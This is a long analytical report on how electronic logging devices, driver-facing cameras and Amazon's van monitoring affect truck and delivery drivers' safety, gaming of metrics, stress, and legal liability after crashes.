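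Even if the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate had worked as planned, the fall in crashes might have been too small to notice. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* gives an average of 1,717 crashes a week in the study's data before the mandate, or about 89,000 a year. The government predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, about 2 percent of that. The study is therefore weak evidence that the mandate prevented no fatigue crashes. It is stronger evidence on unsafe driving, where the change was many times larger.

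### Paid by the mile, against a clock

Truckers paid by the mile earn nothing extra while they wait at a loading dock, but the 14-hour window keeps running. If a driver loses five hours of the window to waiting, the remaining nine are enough for 540 miles at 60 miles an hour, compared with 660 miles in a full 11 hours of driving. At an assumed 60 cents a mile, the wait costs the driver $72. A driver with a paper log could recover the money by understating the wait. With a logging device, the driver can recover it by averaging 73 miles an hour over the nine hours, because the device enforces the hours but the mandate doesn't limit speed.

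Balthrop gave Lockridge a similar explanation in *ELD Mandate* (2022): a dashboard device showing 20 minutes left encourages the driver to rush. Small carriers also lose more time at docks because a driver with one truck and one trailer has to wait, while large companies can leave spare trailers at a customer's site and collect them loaded.

The explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it directly. The best test would be to check whether drivers paid by the hour reacted less to the mandate than drivers paid by the mile, but the National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) found that no public data exist on how each carrier pays its drivers.

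Whether displacement made the roads more dangerous depends on how many crashes each kind of violation causes. Let *h* be the number of crashes that single-truck carriers had because of illegal hours before the mandate, and *u* the number they had because of unsafe driving. If crashes of each kind rise and fall in proportion to violations, then:

Change in crashes = 0.26*u* − 0.43*h*

The change is positive whenever *u* is more than about 1.65 times *h*. Walton College's summary describes fatigue's link to fatal truck crashes as fairly limited and unsafe driving's link as much stronger, which suggests that the true ratio is higher than that. Proportionality is a big assumption, though. Speeding up from 68 to 73 miles an hour on an empty interstate adds less risk than tailgating in traffic, but the violation counts treat both as unsafe driving.

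Some critics told Balthrop that fatigue-related crashes would be a better measure of the mandate. They would better measure whether the device prevented the crashes it was meant to prevent, but total crashes matter more to other people on the road, because being hit by a speeding driver is just as bad as being hit by a tired one.

### Did speeding really rise?

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, told CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry, comparing the eight months before strict enforcement began on April 1, 2018 with the eight months after. He did not dispute the crash findings. He credited telematics, the tracking systems that carriers often buy with a logging device, because they let managers in the office see a truck's speed.

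Bryan's comparison is the weaker of the two. It has no control group, it compares autumn and winter with spring and summer, and its "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force but penalties were lighter. CCJ also does not give the size of the decline. Scott and colleagues compared the same months in consecutive years and used carriers whose logging had not changed as a control group.

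But both findings may be true. Bryan counted speeding across all carriers, and most of their trucks belong to companies with more than one driver. Scott and colleagues found the largest rise among single-truck carriers, and they counted lane changes and close following as well as speeding. If Bryan is right about telematics, his finding even supports the idea of displacement, because speeding fell where a manager could see it and rose among owner-operators who had no manager watching them.

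Another objection is that speeding tickets could have increased because more officers were looking for speeders. The US transport department told Congress that electronic logs take less time to check, which frees officials for other enforcement. But more enforcement would probably have raised large carriers' unsafe-driving violations by a similar amount, and theirs rose by only 6.5 percent.

FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023. Those figures start after the mandate, so they can't show how it affected speeding.

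### What later evidence adds

A separate study, *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (Elking, 2022), reached a similar result for deaths. It compared changes in road deaths before and after the mandate and found that the mandate did not reduce them and may have increased them. Because deaths are rare, chance can change the figures considerably, so the study is better evidence that the mandate had no visible benefit than that it did harm.

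The government has not been able to settle the matter either. In its report to Congress, it said it could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of later events, including new hours rules in 2020, pandemic exemptions and a national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. It was more confident that drivers were complying. The share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 1.19 percent in December 2017 to 0.77 percent in December 2021. But the share was 0.52 percent in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, so more than a third of the first year's improvement had disappeared by December 2021, although two single months are weak evidence of a trend.

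The National Academies' analysis of 1,365 large trucking companies between 2009 and 2022 gives another reason not to treat hours violations as a measure of danger. Companies that relied entirely on leased owner-operators, who drive their own trucks for the company, had 32 percent more hours violations than those that used only employees. But they had about 5 percent fewer injury crashes and 7 percent fewer crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The researchers had no clear explanation, but suggested that owner-operators may be more experienced. A regulator who ranked these companies by hours violations would have rated the employee-only companies as safer, even though they had more injury crashes.

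### Driving softer

Cameras can cause displacement too. Drivers who are reprimanded after each clip from an event recorder soon learn what triggers the camera, and some start braking more gently but keep texting. Bell and colleagues designed the measurements in their controlled trial of warning lights and coaching to account for this problem.

A hypothetical driver holds a phone for a tenth of the time on the road, and a camera saves a clip whenever the driver brakes hard. In the first month the camera saves 40 clips, four of which show the phone. The driver learns to brake gently, and in the sixth month the camera saves 10 clips, one of which shows the phone. A fleet that counts phone events will report a 75 percent fall, even though the driver holds the phone as often as before.

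When a vendor makes the camera more sensitive to keep catching clips, coaches still have something to show drivers, but the number of clips can no longer be compared over time. If the vendor lowers the threshold in month seven and the number of clips doubles, nobody can tell from the count whether driving got worse.

Bell and colleagues' trial avoids that problem by using a single, very sensitive setting. This setting is also harder to dodge, because a driver can avoid hard stops but not every small jolt. The trial measured the share of clips that showed serious risky driving, not the number of clips. In the hypothetical case, that share is 10 percent in both months, so the false improvement disappears.

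The share of clips showing phone use can still mislead if drivers brake more gently only when holding a phone. Fewer clips of phone use would then be saved, but just as many others, so the share would fall even if drivers used their phones just as much. Saving clips at random times, whether or not the vehicle jolted, would solve this, but it would also record drivers when nothing had happened, which many would find more intrusive.

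### Belts, lenses and logbooks

Unlike driving more gently, tampering makes the reading false. A basic seat-belt sensor detects whether the buckle is fastened, so a driver who fastens the belt behind their back silences the alarm and appears fully compliant in the manager's report, but has no protection. A driver-facing camera can catch this if its software checks where the strap lies.

A covered lens is relatively easy to detect, as the Guardian system's "field of view" event shows, but the missing footage still distorts the results. Suppose a fleet's cameras are blocked for 16 percent of clips, the proportion that Bell and colleagues had to discard, and 6 percent of the remaining clips show risky driving. If 20 percent of the blocked clips would also have shown risky driving, the true figure is 8.2 percent, but a fleet that counts blocked clips as safe would report 5 percent.

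Some drivers avoid the equipment because of how managers use it. Hazarika and colleagues found that when safety technology is poorly integrated, drivers can avoid it, rely on it too much or become less vigilant over time. A driver may cover the camera to hide phone use or only to eat lunch without being watched, and the tampering event looks the same in both cases.

The largest tampering problem in trucking is with logbooks, and companies are deeply involved. For years, vendors could register a logging device simply by declaring that it met the rules. FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn* describes a market for devices that let companies edit drivers' hours. Dave Moss, a safety manager with 40 years in the industry, told FreightWaves that staff overseas had been editing logs at his last company so drivers could keep going. When he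 objected, managers told him they had to do it to make money, and he resigned.

Falsifying driving logs can save a trucking company a lot of money, if Zach Meiborg's figures are right. Meiborg, who runs a trucking company in Illinois, says trucks with falsified logs cover 4,000 to 5,000 miles a week, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for trucks with honest logs. The extra miles spread out fixed costs, which he says cuts the cost per mile from about $2.30 to $1.80. At an average of 60 miles an hour, 5,000 miles takes 83 hours. A single driver limited to 11 hours a day could legally drive only 77 hours in a week, even before counting any weekly limit. Electronic logging devices were supposed to make such weeks impossible, but a company that falsifies its electronic logs now has records that look more trustworthy than paper ones did.

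Nobody knows how common this is. Joshua Kreyer, a manager at a sister company of Meiborg's, estimated that at least 30 percent of trucks break the rules. Both men compete with those who cheat, so they may overestimate the problem. Official counts are far lower. Since April 1, 2026, tampering has been grounds for taking a driver off the road, and inspectors made it the focus of a three-day campaign in May. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* reports 146 orders for tampering in 54,575 inspections, about one in 374.

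That count is probably much too low. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* found that inspectors had mixed success in spotting remotely rewritten logs, since a well-falsified log shows no obvious errors. Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026) shows that the organisers had also announced the dates and the focus in February, so anyone with a falsified log had about three months to arrange to be off the road during the inspections.

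### How companies change the count

A company can improve its figures without falsifying anything, because it usually controls the monitoring system's settings. Suppose a camera records 100 eye closures of at least 1.5 seconds in a month, and 40 of them last at least 2.5 seconds. A manager who raises the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds cuts the number of recorded fatigue events by 60 percent. The manager may have a good reason, such as drivers' complaints about false alarms. But unless the company records when the setting changed, next year's safety report will show fewer fatigue events, and readers won't be able to tell that the new threshold caused the drop.

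Companies can also influence which crashes count. The US truck regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), lets carriers ask it to leave certain crashes out of their safety scores if the driver could not have prevented them. This sounds fair, since being hit by a drunk motorist reveals little about a trucking company. Scott and Balthrop studied who used the scheme, and Lockridge gives their figures:

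| Carrier size | Crashes | Crashes the carrier disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | 15,935 | 23 | 0.1% |
| More than 5,000 trucks | 8,291 | 763 | 9.2% |

Large carriers have staff to file crash disputes, while an owner-operator is out driving. As a result, even without any company lying, large firms appear 25 percent safer relative to independent drivers when the count includes only at-fault crashes, and the adjusted count is no better at predicting future crashes. ATRI's study of driver-facing cameras collects from fleets the number of their crashes that the regulator judged non-preventable, so it could inherit the same bias if fleets with cameras file more disputes. They may well do so, because footage makes a dispute easier to win. Using total crashes per mile would avoid the problem.

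Injuries are even easier to leave out of the record, because often only the worker knows about them. If a warehouse team gets a bonus for a month without injuries, a worker with a sore back has a reason to keep quiet, and so do colleagues who would lose money. Posture sensors introduced that month would then get credit for the lack of reported injuries. The pressure to keep quiet can be strong even without a bonus, as the London bus drivers' fear of admitting tiredness shows. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so if sprains fall while fractures stay level, an employer should suspect underreporting before crediting the sensors.

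Companies also adapt by finding new uses for the device the law made them buy to record drivers' hours. *Labor Under Many Eyes*, an essay from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that the mandate became the basis for much wider surveillance by employers because vendors bundle other tracking with the compulsory log. Bryan's account of telematics gives the industry's view of the same development, which is that it made drivers slow down.

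### Making a measure harder to game

A measure is harder to game when the people it judges do not control it. The logging devices lacked this protection because vendors certified their own products. CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* reports that in December 2025 the regulator began checking applicants' details and comparing new devices with those it had already removed. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that it revoked 133 devices at once in November 2026, the most ever, though FleetOwner put the number at 121. Removing a device may achieve little if its software survives under another brand name, which Heavy Duty Trucking warns is common. The American Trucking Associations now wants independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of vendors (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD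 Certification*).

Certification tests the device on one day, so inspectors also need records that neither the driver nor the company can edit. Executives who spoke to FreightWaves suggested comparing logs with toll timestamps, fuel purchases and GPS data. If a toll was paid for a truck in Ohio while its log showed the driver asleep in Indiana, the log is false. Cameras need similar checks. A fleet can record who changed a threshold and when, report how many hours the camera could not read the driver's face, and have outsiders score a random sample of clips at a fixed setting, as Bell and colleagues did.

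A scheme also needs to measure the behaviour people are likely to switch to. Under the logging mandate that was speeding, which regulators could have predicted from how drivers are paid. Adding a rule for each new behaviour has limits, though. FMCSA withdrew a proposal to fit speed limiters to heavy trucks, and in *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) it argued that driving slower than the surrounding traffic was a hazard. Balthrop, whose research might seem to support limiters, had raised a similar worry about frustrated motorists stuck behind slow trucks. In the same document, FMCSA kept its exemption from electronic logging for trucks older than model year 2000, so a company can still avoid the device by running old trucks, which may lack newer safety equipment.

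Paying drivers for time at the dock or making the clock less rigid would instead weaken the reason for gaming. FMCSA is preparing two pilot programmes for 2027, one of which would let drivers pause the 14-hour window, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). If Scott and colleagues are right about displacement, drivers who can pause the clock should pick up fewer speeding violations than similar drivers who can't. FMCSA already collects the violation data needed to check this.

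## What does monitoring do to the people monitored?

Monitoring can wear workers down even if it prevents crashes. Drivers normally decide when to brake or rest and whether the road is safe to drive on, and they lose some of that control when software scores each decision. They can lose a bonus or a job over a bad reading. False alarms add to the strain, and people who hear too many start ignoring the true ones, which safety specialists call alarm fatigue. Long-haul truckers also sleep in their cabs, so a driver-facing camera points into their living space. In warehouses and delivery vans, employers often use the same devices to measure output, which pushes people to work faster.

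Monitoring can also help workers. Footage can clear a driver wrongly accused by another motorist. An alert may persuade a tired driver to stop an hour earlier, and most drivers would welcome a call from a dispatcher offering to send a replacement. People who work alone may feel safer if they know someone will notice when they need help.

Most research on these effects comes from jobs in which nobody is in much physical danger.

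### Evidence from call centres and laboratories

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring of workers since the 1980s. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 63 studies. It reports each result as a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means that monitoring and the outcome are unrelated.

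| Outcome | Groups of participants | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Deliberate rule-breaking, such as loafing | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The correlation between monitoring and stress is small, at 0.11. If a company monitored half its staff and stress followed a bell curve, 54 in every 100 monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 46 in every 100 others. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects matter because people may be monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but the correlation does not show how stress builds up.

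In workplaces, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16. In laboratories it was zero, perhaps because the participants were often students doing tasks such as folding paper aeroplanes, with no wages at stake. The workplace figure is more relevant to drivers but harder to interpret, because most of those studies did not assign monitoring at random. Simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor, and they may be stressful even without monitoring.

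The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not, which looks worrying for in-cab alerts. But all 11 groups without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may have little to do with feedback.

Siegel and colleagues also wanted to test whether monitoring causes less stress when it serves the worker's own interests, as safety monitoring is supposed to, but they found too few studies. They excluded research on electronic monitoring of handwashing in hospitals because handwashing is a single, well-defined behaviour and most work isn't. Wearing a seat belt is too, so handwashing monitoring may be closer to truck cameras than the kinds of monitoring they included. Most of the remaining studies took place in call centres or laboratories, and the average participant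 was 29 years old.

An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), similarly found that monitoring was stressful whatever its features, although workers had better attitudes when employers were open about it and less invasive. Explaining a camera well may therefore reduce complaints without reducing stress.

### Monitoring for speed and monitoring for safety

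Surveys cover a wider range of jobs. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, asked 1,273 US workers in all industries about monitoring, and compared those whose employers tracked their productivity electronically all the time with those whose employers never did:

| Share of workers who reported | Productivity always tracked | Never tracked |
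|---|---|---|
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Feeling anxious at work | 53% | 41% |
| A work injury in the past year | 9% | 4% |
| An injury that needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |

After adjustment for the kind of worker and workplace, the injury figures were 9.6 and 5.2 percent. The gap is uncertain because only about 90 respondents, 7 percent of the total, had an injury. Tracking also may not be the cause, since employers who track output constantly may run workplaces that are more dangerous in ways the adjustment misses.

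Monitoring was linked to injuries or an unsafe pace when workers believed it was for discipline, but not when they believed it was for health and safety. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to discipline people, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that the purpose of monitoring matters. It probably does, but the survey measured what workers believed about the purpose, and people who feel well treated are more likely to think their employer has good motives. Truck cameras are used for both safety and discipline. Drivers who expect punishment, as most London bus drivers in Unite's survey did, may not see a fatigue camera as a safety device, even if the operator intends it as one.

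GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025, draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. Thirteen of the studies found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, and four found that it increases the risk. These counts are less informative than they seem, because the 13 include a paper on designing an antenna for tracking workers and a pilot study of ballet dancers. GAO also lists one paper, on forearm sensors for construction workers, as evidence of both reduced and increased risk.

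Eight studies found that continuous surveillance harms workers' mental health, and two found that workers feel safer when employers use monitoring for safety. GAO acknowledges that many of the studies it reviewed relied on workers' own reports, few used clinical measures, and some did not follow people over time. It interviewed organisations including unions' technology specialists, civil liberties advocates and the security industry, but no trucking company or drivers' association.

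### How truck drivers rate the cameras

Truck drivers strongly dislike cameras that point at them. In a 2023 survey by the trucking industry's research institute, ATRI, they rated driver-facing cameras an average of 2.2 out of 10 (Transport Topics, *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*, 2023). Drivers who used road-facing cameras rated those 8.19. Drivers evidently accept cameras that record traffic, because the footage usually protects them, but object to being watched while they drive.

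In the survey of 2,100 drivers, those who already had driver-facing cameras rated them slightly higher, at 2.6, according to *Research*, an article for Heavy Duty Trucking (Wendt, 2023). Drivers may get used to the cameras, or those who hate them most may avoid companies that use them.

Drivers rated the cameras lowest on privacy. Some described cameras that switched on at random or safety managers who discussed off-duty footage, though ATRI calls such incidents rare. Women rated how well the cameras protected their privacy 24 percent lower than men did, and some reported voyeurism, comments on their appearance and sexual harassment by employees who reviewed the footage. Saving only events barely helps, since cameras that do so scored 1.86 for privacy and cameras that record continuously scored 1.58.

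ATRI also found that approval was 87 percent higher among drivers whose companies used the footage for coaching, training and improving safety programmes. But drivers with cameras averaged only 2.6, so the group with lower approval probably scored no more than that. The other group would then have scored at most 4.9, just under the middle of the scale.

In its summary of *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras*, ATRI writes that approval "increased by 87 percent" when companies used footage to coach drivers. However, the survey compared different drivers at different companies, so it didn't show that any driver's opinion had changed. A company that coaches well may also pay better and plan easier schedules, and its drivers may like the camera because they like the company. Drivers who trust their managers may also be more likely to notice or believe that the footage is for coaching.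 The comparison is a good reason to try coaching, but it can't show that adding coaching at a bad company would raise approval by 87 percent. The survey also didn't measure stress or crashes.

The main benefit companies offer drivers in return is protection from false accusations. Legal and insurance specialists told ATRI they estimated that driver-facing footage, when it exists, clears the driver in 52 percent of insurance claims and 49 percent of lawsuits. A road-facing camera would have cleared some of the same drivers. Drivers with cameras rated the effect on lawsuits 4 out of 10, though those who had been through a lawsuit involving the footage were more positive. The survey may have missed some drivers whose footage counted against them, because they no longer drive.

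### Levy's truckers

Interviews explain the hostility better than ratings do. The sociologist and lawyer Karen Levy interviewed truckers at length about electronic logging devices for the book *Data Driven*. Levinson (2023), in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, summarises the book's argument that electronic tracking is "completely antithetical to truckers’ professional identity". Many truckers see themselves as skilled people who know when they are fit to drive, and they felt the government's mandate treated them as liars.

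Levy also saw the devices shift power from drivers to the office. The tracking software that companies add to them can track the truck minute by minute and send the driver a reprimand for braking too hard. A dispatcher watching the truck's data and the Weather Channel may overrule a driver who thinks the weather is too rough and order them to drive. That takes the decision away from the person who can see the road, and could cause a crash even if the driver is calm.

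Electronic logs also changed roadside inspections. Officers used to take a paper logbook away and check it against receipts while the driver waited. With electronic logs, they often had to work inside the cab beside the driver, and Levy found that these encounters became "reluctantly collaborative". Inspections became fewer and less effective, so drivers lost privacy and the public did not get better enforcement.

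Levinson faults the book for ignoring how heavily US taxpayers subsidise trucking, but this criticism does not affect the fieldwork. The main limitation here is that Levy studied logging devices rather than fatigue cameras. Interviews can show how monitoring feels to drivers, but not how many feel that way.

### Do drivers quit?

Some drivers presumably dislike the cameras enough to leave, but no reliable figures on turnover after installation have turned up. The closest evidence comes from a conference panel described in Transport Topics' *Fleet Executives Split on Inward-Facing Cameras* (2023). Fortune Transportation, a Minnesota carrier, polled its drivers after installing driver-facing cameras and then removed the cameras, which its general manager called a positive move. Big M Transportation, in Mississippi, kept its cameras, and its safety chief said complaints had faded over time.

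Complaints about monitoring can fade because the people who complained have left. Suppose 50 of a fleet's 100 drivers object to the cameras, 30 of them quit, and the company replaces them with drivers who accept cameras. The share who object falls from 50 to 20 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. If the drivers who quit were experienced and could easily find other work, the fleet may also have lost some of its safest people.

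A carrier could use its own payroll records to test whether cameras make drivers quit, by installing them at some depots before others and comparing resignations. It should count drivers dismissed because of the footage separately, so that the removal of reckless drivers, which is a benefit of the cameras, isn't mixed with the loss of good ones.

### Amazon's delivery vans

Amazon's vans show what happens when camera readings determine pay. Most of the drivers work for small contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. In early 2021 Amazon began fitting the vans with Netradyne cameras that detect events such as following too closely and sometimes speak to the driver. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) describes an internal document setting out the scoring at that time:

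| Event | What triggers it | Level for a contractor's top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front | 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Failing to stop fully at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn or running a red light, which counts as 10 events | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |

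Safety and compliance, which include speeding and seat belts, made up 40 percent of a contractor's weekly score. Each driver also got a weekly rating, from "fantastic" to "poor".

The limits are strict. If a trip is one driver's daily route, a contractor with 20 drivers working five days a week makes 100 trips a week and can have five following-distance events in that time, or one per driver every four weeks. One contractor told Vice that a "fantastic" rating earned an extra 15 cents per package. For a company delivering 20,000 packages a week, a sixth event could put a $3,000 weekly bonus at risk.

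Contractors pass the pressure on to their drivers. After seat-belt violations cost one contractor thousands of dollars, it told its drivers they would lose their bonus for a single event of any kind, although Amazon's scheme allowed a few per 100 trips. Vice's interviewees described lost bonuses, lost prizes and angry phone calls, but not dismissals.

#### Wrong alerts

Drivers complained most about events they could not prevent. When a car cut in front, the driver got an alert to keep a safe distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, a 0.6-second gap is about 8 metres, and a van needs a moment to drop back, so a careful driver in heavy traffic can easily trigger the event. Drivers also reported distraction alerts for checking a mirror, and stop-sign violations at yield signs or on dirt roads with no sign. Some began stopping twice at junctions, once for the camera and once where they could see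 the traffic. Others put stickers over the lens, and Entrepreneur reports that some wore sunglasses so the camera would not register their eye movements as distraction.

Amazon told Vice that its staff manually review every event a contractor appeals. Four drivers and one contractor said successful appeals were nearly impossible, and the contractor added that there were too many events for appealing to be worthwhile. Vice spoke to only six drivers and one contractor, out of 115,000 drivers and 2,000 companies, so the article can't show how often the camera is wrong. Amazon could help show this by publishing how many events its reviewers overturn.

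Amazon also said that accidents had fallen by 48 percent and distracted driving by 75 percent since the cameras were installed. Distracted driving is only a proxy for safety, and drivers can lower the recorded figure with stickers and sunglasses. The accident figure matters more, but Amazon gave no comparison group, even though it was installing the cameras in its contractors' vans in stages and could have compared vans with and without them.

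#### Five years later

Most of Amazon's delivery fleet still has cameras, according to *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (Jacobin, 2026) by C. R. Calabria, a former Amazon delivery driver. Calabria writes that the software analyses all driving time and that the video of each event goes to Amazon, the contractor and the driver. If so, drivers can at least see what they are accused of. In 2021, by contrast, a driver in Texas told Vice that his company had asked Amazon for the images behind his events and got no answer. Calabria says the system still reports infractions that did not happen.

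Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, reports that a quarter of a million US delivery drivers log in to Amazon's app by facial recognition at the start of each shift. The login data is therefore biometric even in the strict sense. Calabria and Rosenblum both campaign against the system, and neither gives error rates. The scoring limits above date from 2021, and Amazon may have changed them.

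Amazon is also introducing glasses with a camera and a display for delivery instructions. They are meant to replace the phone so that drivers can watch where they are walking, and Calabria thinks they will probably make the job safer. They switch on when the van parks, which is when the van's cameras stop being useful. According to *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says "The intent has never been stuff like surveillance", though truckers' logging devices also had a narrower purpose at first.

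Amazon sets different terms for cameras at the outside trucking companies that haul its freight. It pays mileage bonuses to those that fit dash cams, and Amazon Relay, the programme that hires them, promises that Amazon will receive data only on collisions, will not use it to manage individual drivers, and will not let it affect a company's performance score. The trucking companies can still score their own drivers. One that Amazon quotes pays half of its safety bonus to the drivers with the highest safety scores.

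### Can stress itself cause injuries?

Some drivers think monitoring makes them less safe. One told ATRI that driver-facing cameras "actually endanger my safety and those around me" because being watched made the driver nervous. In the same survey, drivers said continuous recording left them anxious in difficult situations, which is when they most need to concentrate. A contractor told Vice that the camera beeped all day and was a massive distraction.

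These accounts are plausible, but nobody appears to have followed drivers before and after cameras were installed to see whether those who became more stressed also crashed more. In the survey by Hertel-Fernandez, workers under constant productivity tracking were about three times as likely as untracked workers to report an unsafe pace, but only 1.3 times as likely to report anxiety. Hurrying looks like a more probable cause of the tracked workers' extra injuries than worry, though the survey cannot separate the two.

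Regulators have had trouble proving even that. Hertel-Fernandez writes that Washington state's labour agency cited Amazon after finding that its practices, including productivity tracking, forced warehouse and delivery workers to work at unsafe speeds. A judge later cleared the company of those citations.

If stress does cause crashes, a fleet that tracks only proxies such as phone use will miss them. Suppose cameras and coaching prevent 20 of every 100 crashes, but nervousness and distracting alarms cause 5 new ones. Crashes fall by 15 percent, while the fleet's records show a large drop in phone use and don't show the 5 new crashes. If supervisors later stop coaching and the cameras prevent only 5 crashes, there is no overall benefit, and drivers still have to work under the cameras. A trial that counts all crashes would include this harm even if nobody measured stress. To find out why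 the benefit was smaller than expected, the researchers would also need to ask drivers about stress and sleep before the cameras arrived and again several months later.

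## Who bears the blame and the cost after an accident?

Suppose a truck driver falls asleep and hits a car. The driver breaks a leg, and a woman in the car loses a leg. The trucking company's driver monitoring system has a clip of the driver's closed eyes and a record of six fatigue events from earlier that month. US law treats the two injuries separately, and the stored events matter much more to the woman's claim than to the driver's.

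### The legal routes

The driver can claim workers' compensation, which is insurance that employers pay for. It covers medical bills and part of the lost wages regardless of who was at fault, and in return employees generally cannot sue their employer. Falling asleep is at worst careless, so the clip should not affect the driver's claim.

Some states make an exception for deliberate misconduct. California generally halves the award if the worker's serious and wilful misconduct caused the injury, and raises it by half if the employer's did. The employer could ask for the reduction if the monitoring log shows that the driver ignored three instructions to pull over. The driver could ask for the increase if the log shows that a dispatcher took the monitoring centre's calls but still sent the driver back out. Reported cases of either kind involving fatigue cameras or wearable sensors are hard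 to find.

The woman has to sue. To win against the driver, she must prove negligence, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this injured her. If the driver was an employee on duty, the employer has to pay for that negligence even if it did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. She can also accuse the company of negligent supervision. If its conduct was much worse than careless, the jury may add punitive damages, which are meant as punishment, on top of compensation.

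| Route | What the injured person must show | What a stored alert can change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | The injury happened at work | Usually nothing, unless it points to wilful misconduct |
| Negligence claim against the driver | The driver was careless and caused the harm | It can show that the driver had a warning and kept going |
| Vicarious liability | An employee was careless while working | Little, unless the company denies that it controlled the driver |
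| Negligent supervision | The employer knew or should have known of the danger and failed to act | It can put a date on the employer's knowledge |
| Punitive damages | Conduct much worse than carelessness | A series of ignored alerts can look like indifference |

The six earlier fatigue events are most useful for the negligent supervision claim. The test for that claim includes what the company should have known, so the company can't easily defend itself by saying that nobody opened the web portal.

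Stored alerts can also mislead a jury. In the well-rested fleet in the earlier example, only about 1 percent of the alerts in the cab were correct, so a list of 100 alerts would contain about one real fatigue event but would sound like 100 warnings in court. If a company keeps only the events an analyst has confirmed, its list will be shorter, more accurate and fairer to the driver.

The jury may never see the list. In many US states, an employer that accepts vicarious liability can have the negligent supervision claim dismissed, because courts reason that it will pay the full compensation anyway. The woman still gets her money, except perhaps for punitive damages, but nobody examines what the company did about the six events.

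### How often footage helps the driver

In ATRI's 2023 survey, lawyers and insurers estimated how often footage proved a driver negligent as well as how often it cleared one. Heavy Duty Trucking gives both figures, along with the lawyers' estimates for road-facing cameras:

| Type of footage | Helped clear the driver | Helped prove negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing, lawsuits | 49% | 39% |
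| Road-facing, lawsuits | 63% | 36% |
| Driver-facing, insurance claims | 52% | 38% |

Driver-facing footage helped to prove about 8 drivers negligent in lawsuits for every 10 it helped to clear, compared with about 6 for road-facing footage. Taken literally, the estimates also mean that road-facing footage settles 99 percent of cases by itself, so a driver-facing camera would add almost nothing for a company that already films the road. The estimates are surely too rough to take literally, and only a driver-facing camera can disprove a claim that the driver was on the phone. Still, they weaken the argument that companies film drivers for the drivers' own protection.

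The respondents were outside defence lawyers, companies' own lawyers, and specialists in claims or risk management. Most had more than 20 years' experience, but they were estimating rather than counting cases, and apparently none of them represented injured people. They may underestimate how often cameras help, because a case may never reach a defence lawyer if footage disproves the accusation on the first day. But they may also overestimate it, because people who advise companies to install cameras may remember the successes better.

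According to Transport Topics, the respondents also estimated that driver-facing footage led to a settlement instead of a trial in 86 percent of cases. Settling saves the company legal costs but does not clear the driver of blame.

#### What to keep and what to delete

The lawyers worried that plaintiffs might search a company's footage for bad habits. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the injured person's lawyers can demand that footage. That is why 88 percent of the legal respondents preferred cameras that save footage only of events, although 77 percent had seen such a camera miss critical behaviour. Drivers also prefer these cameras. *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) puts their approval 22 percent higher for event-based cameras than for continuous ones.

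The lawyers advised companies to keep footage of an incident until the deadline for suing has passed, usually two years, and to delete incident-free video regularly so that nobody can use it against them. This is normally legal as long as no lawsuit is under way or expected. It puts drivers at a disadvantage, though, because the remaining footage mostly shows their worst moments. They lose the record of their uneventful driving, along with any video of a driver yawning at the end of every long shift, which would be evidence that the roster was at fault.

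The lawyers gave a similar warning about coaching. If a company repeatedly coaches a driver for the same fault and that fault then causes a crash, plaintiffs can use the coaching records against the company. Records showing that a driver improved after coaching help the company. The lawyers also advised against recording minor faults as incidents, since that creates unnecessary evidence of negligence. A company could respond by coaching better, or by removing a driver who does not improve. It could also coach less and record less, which might help its defence but would not make anyone safer.

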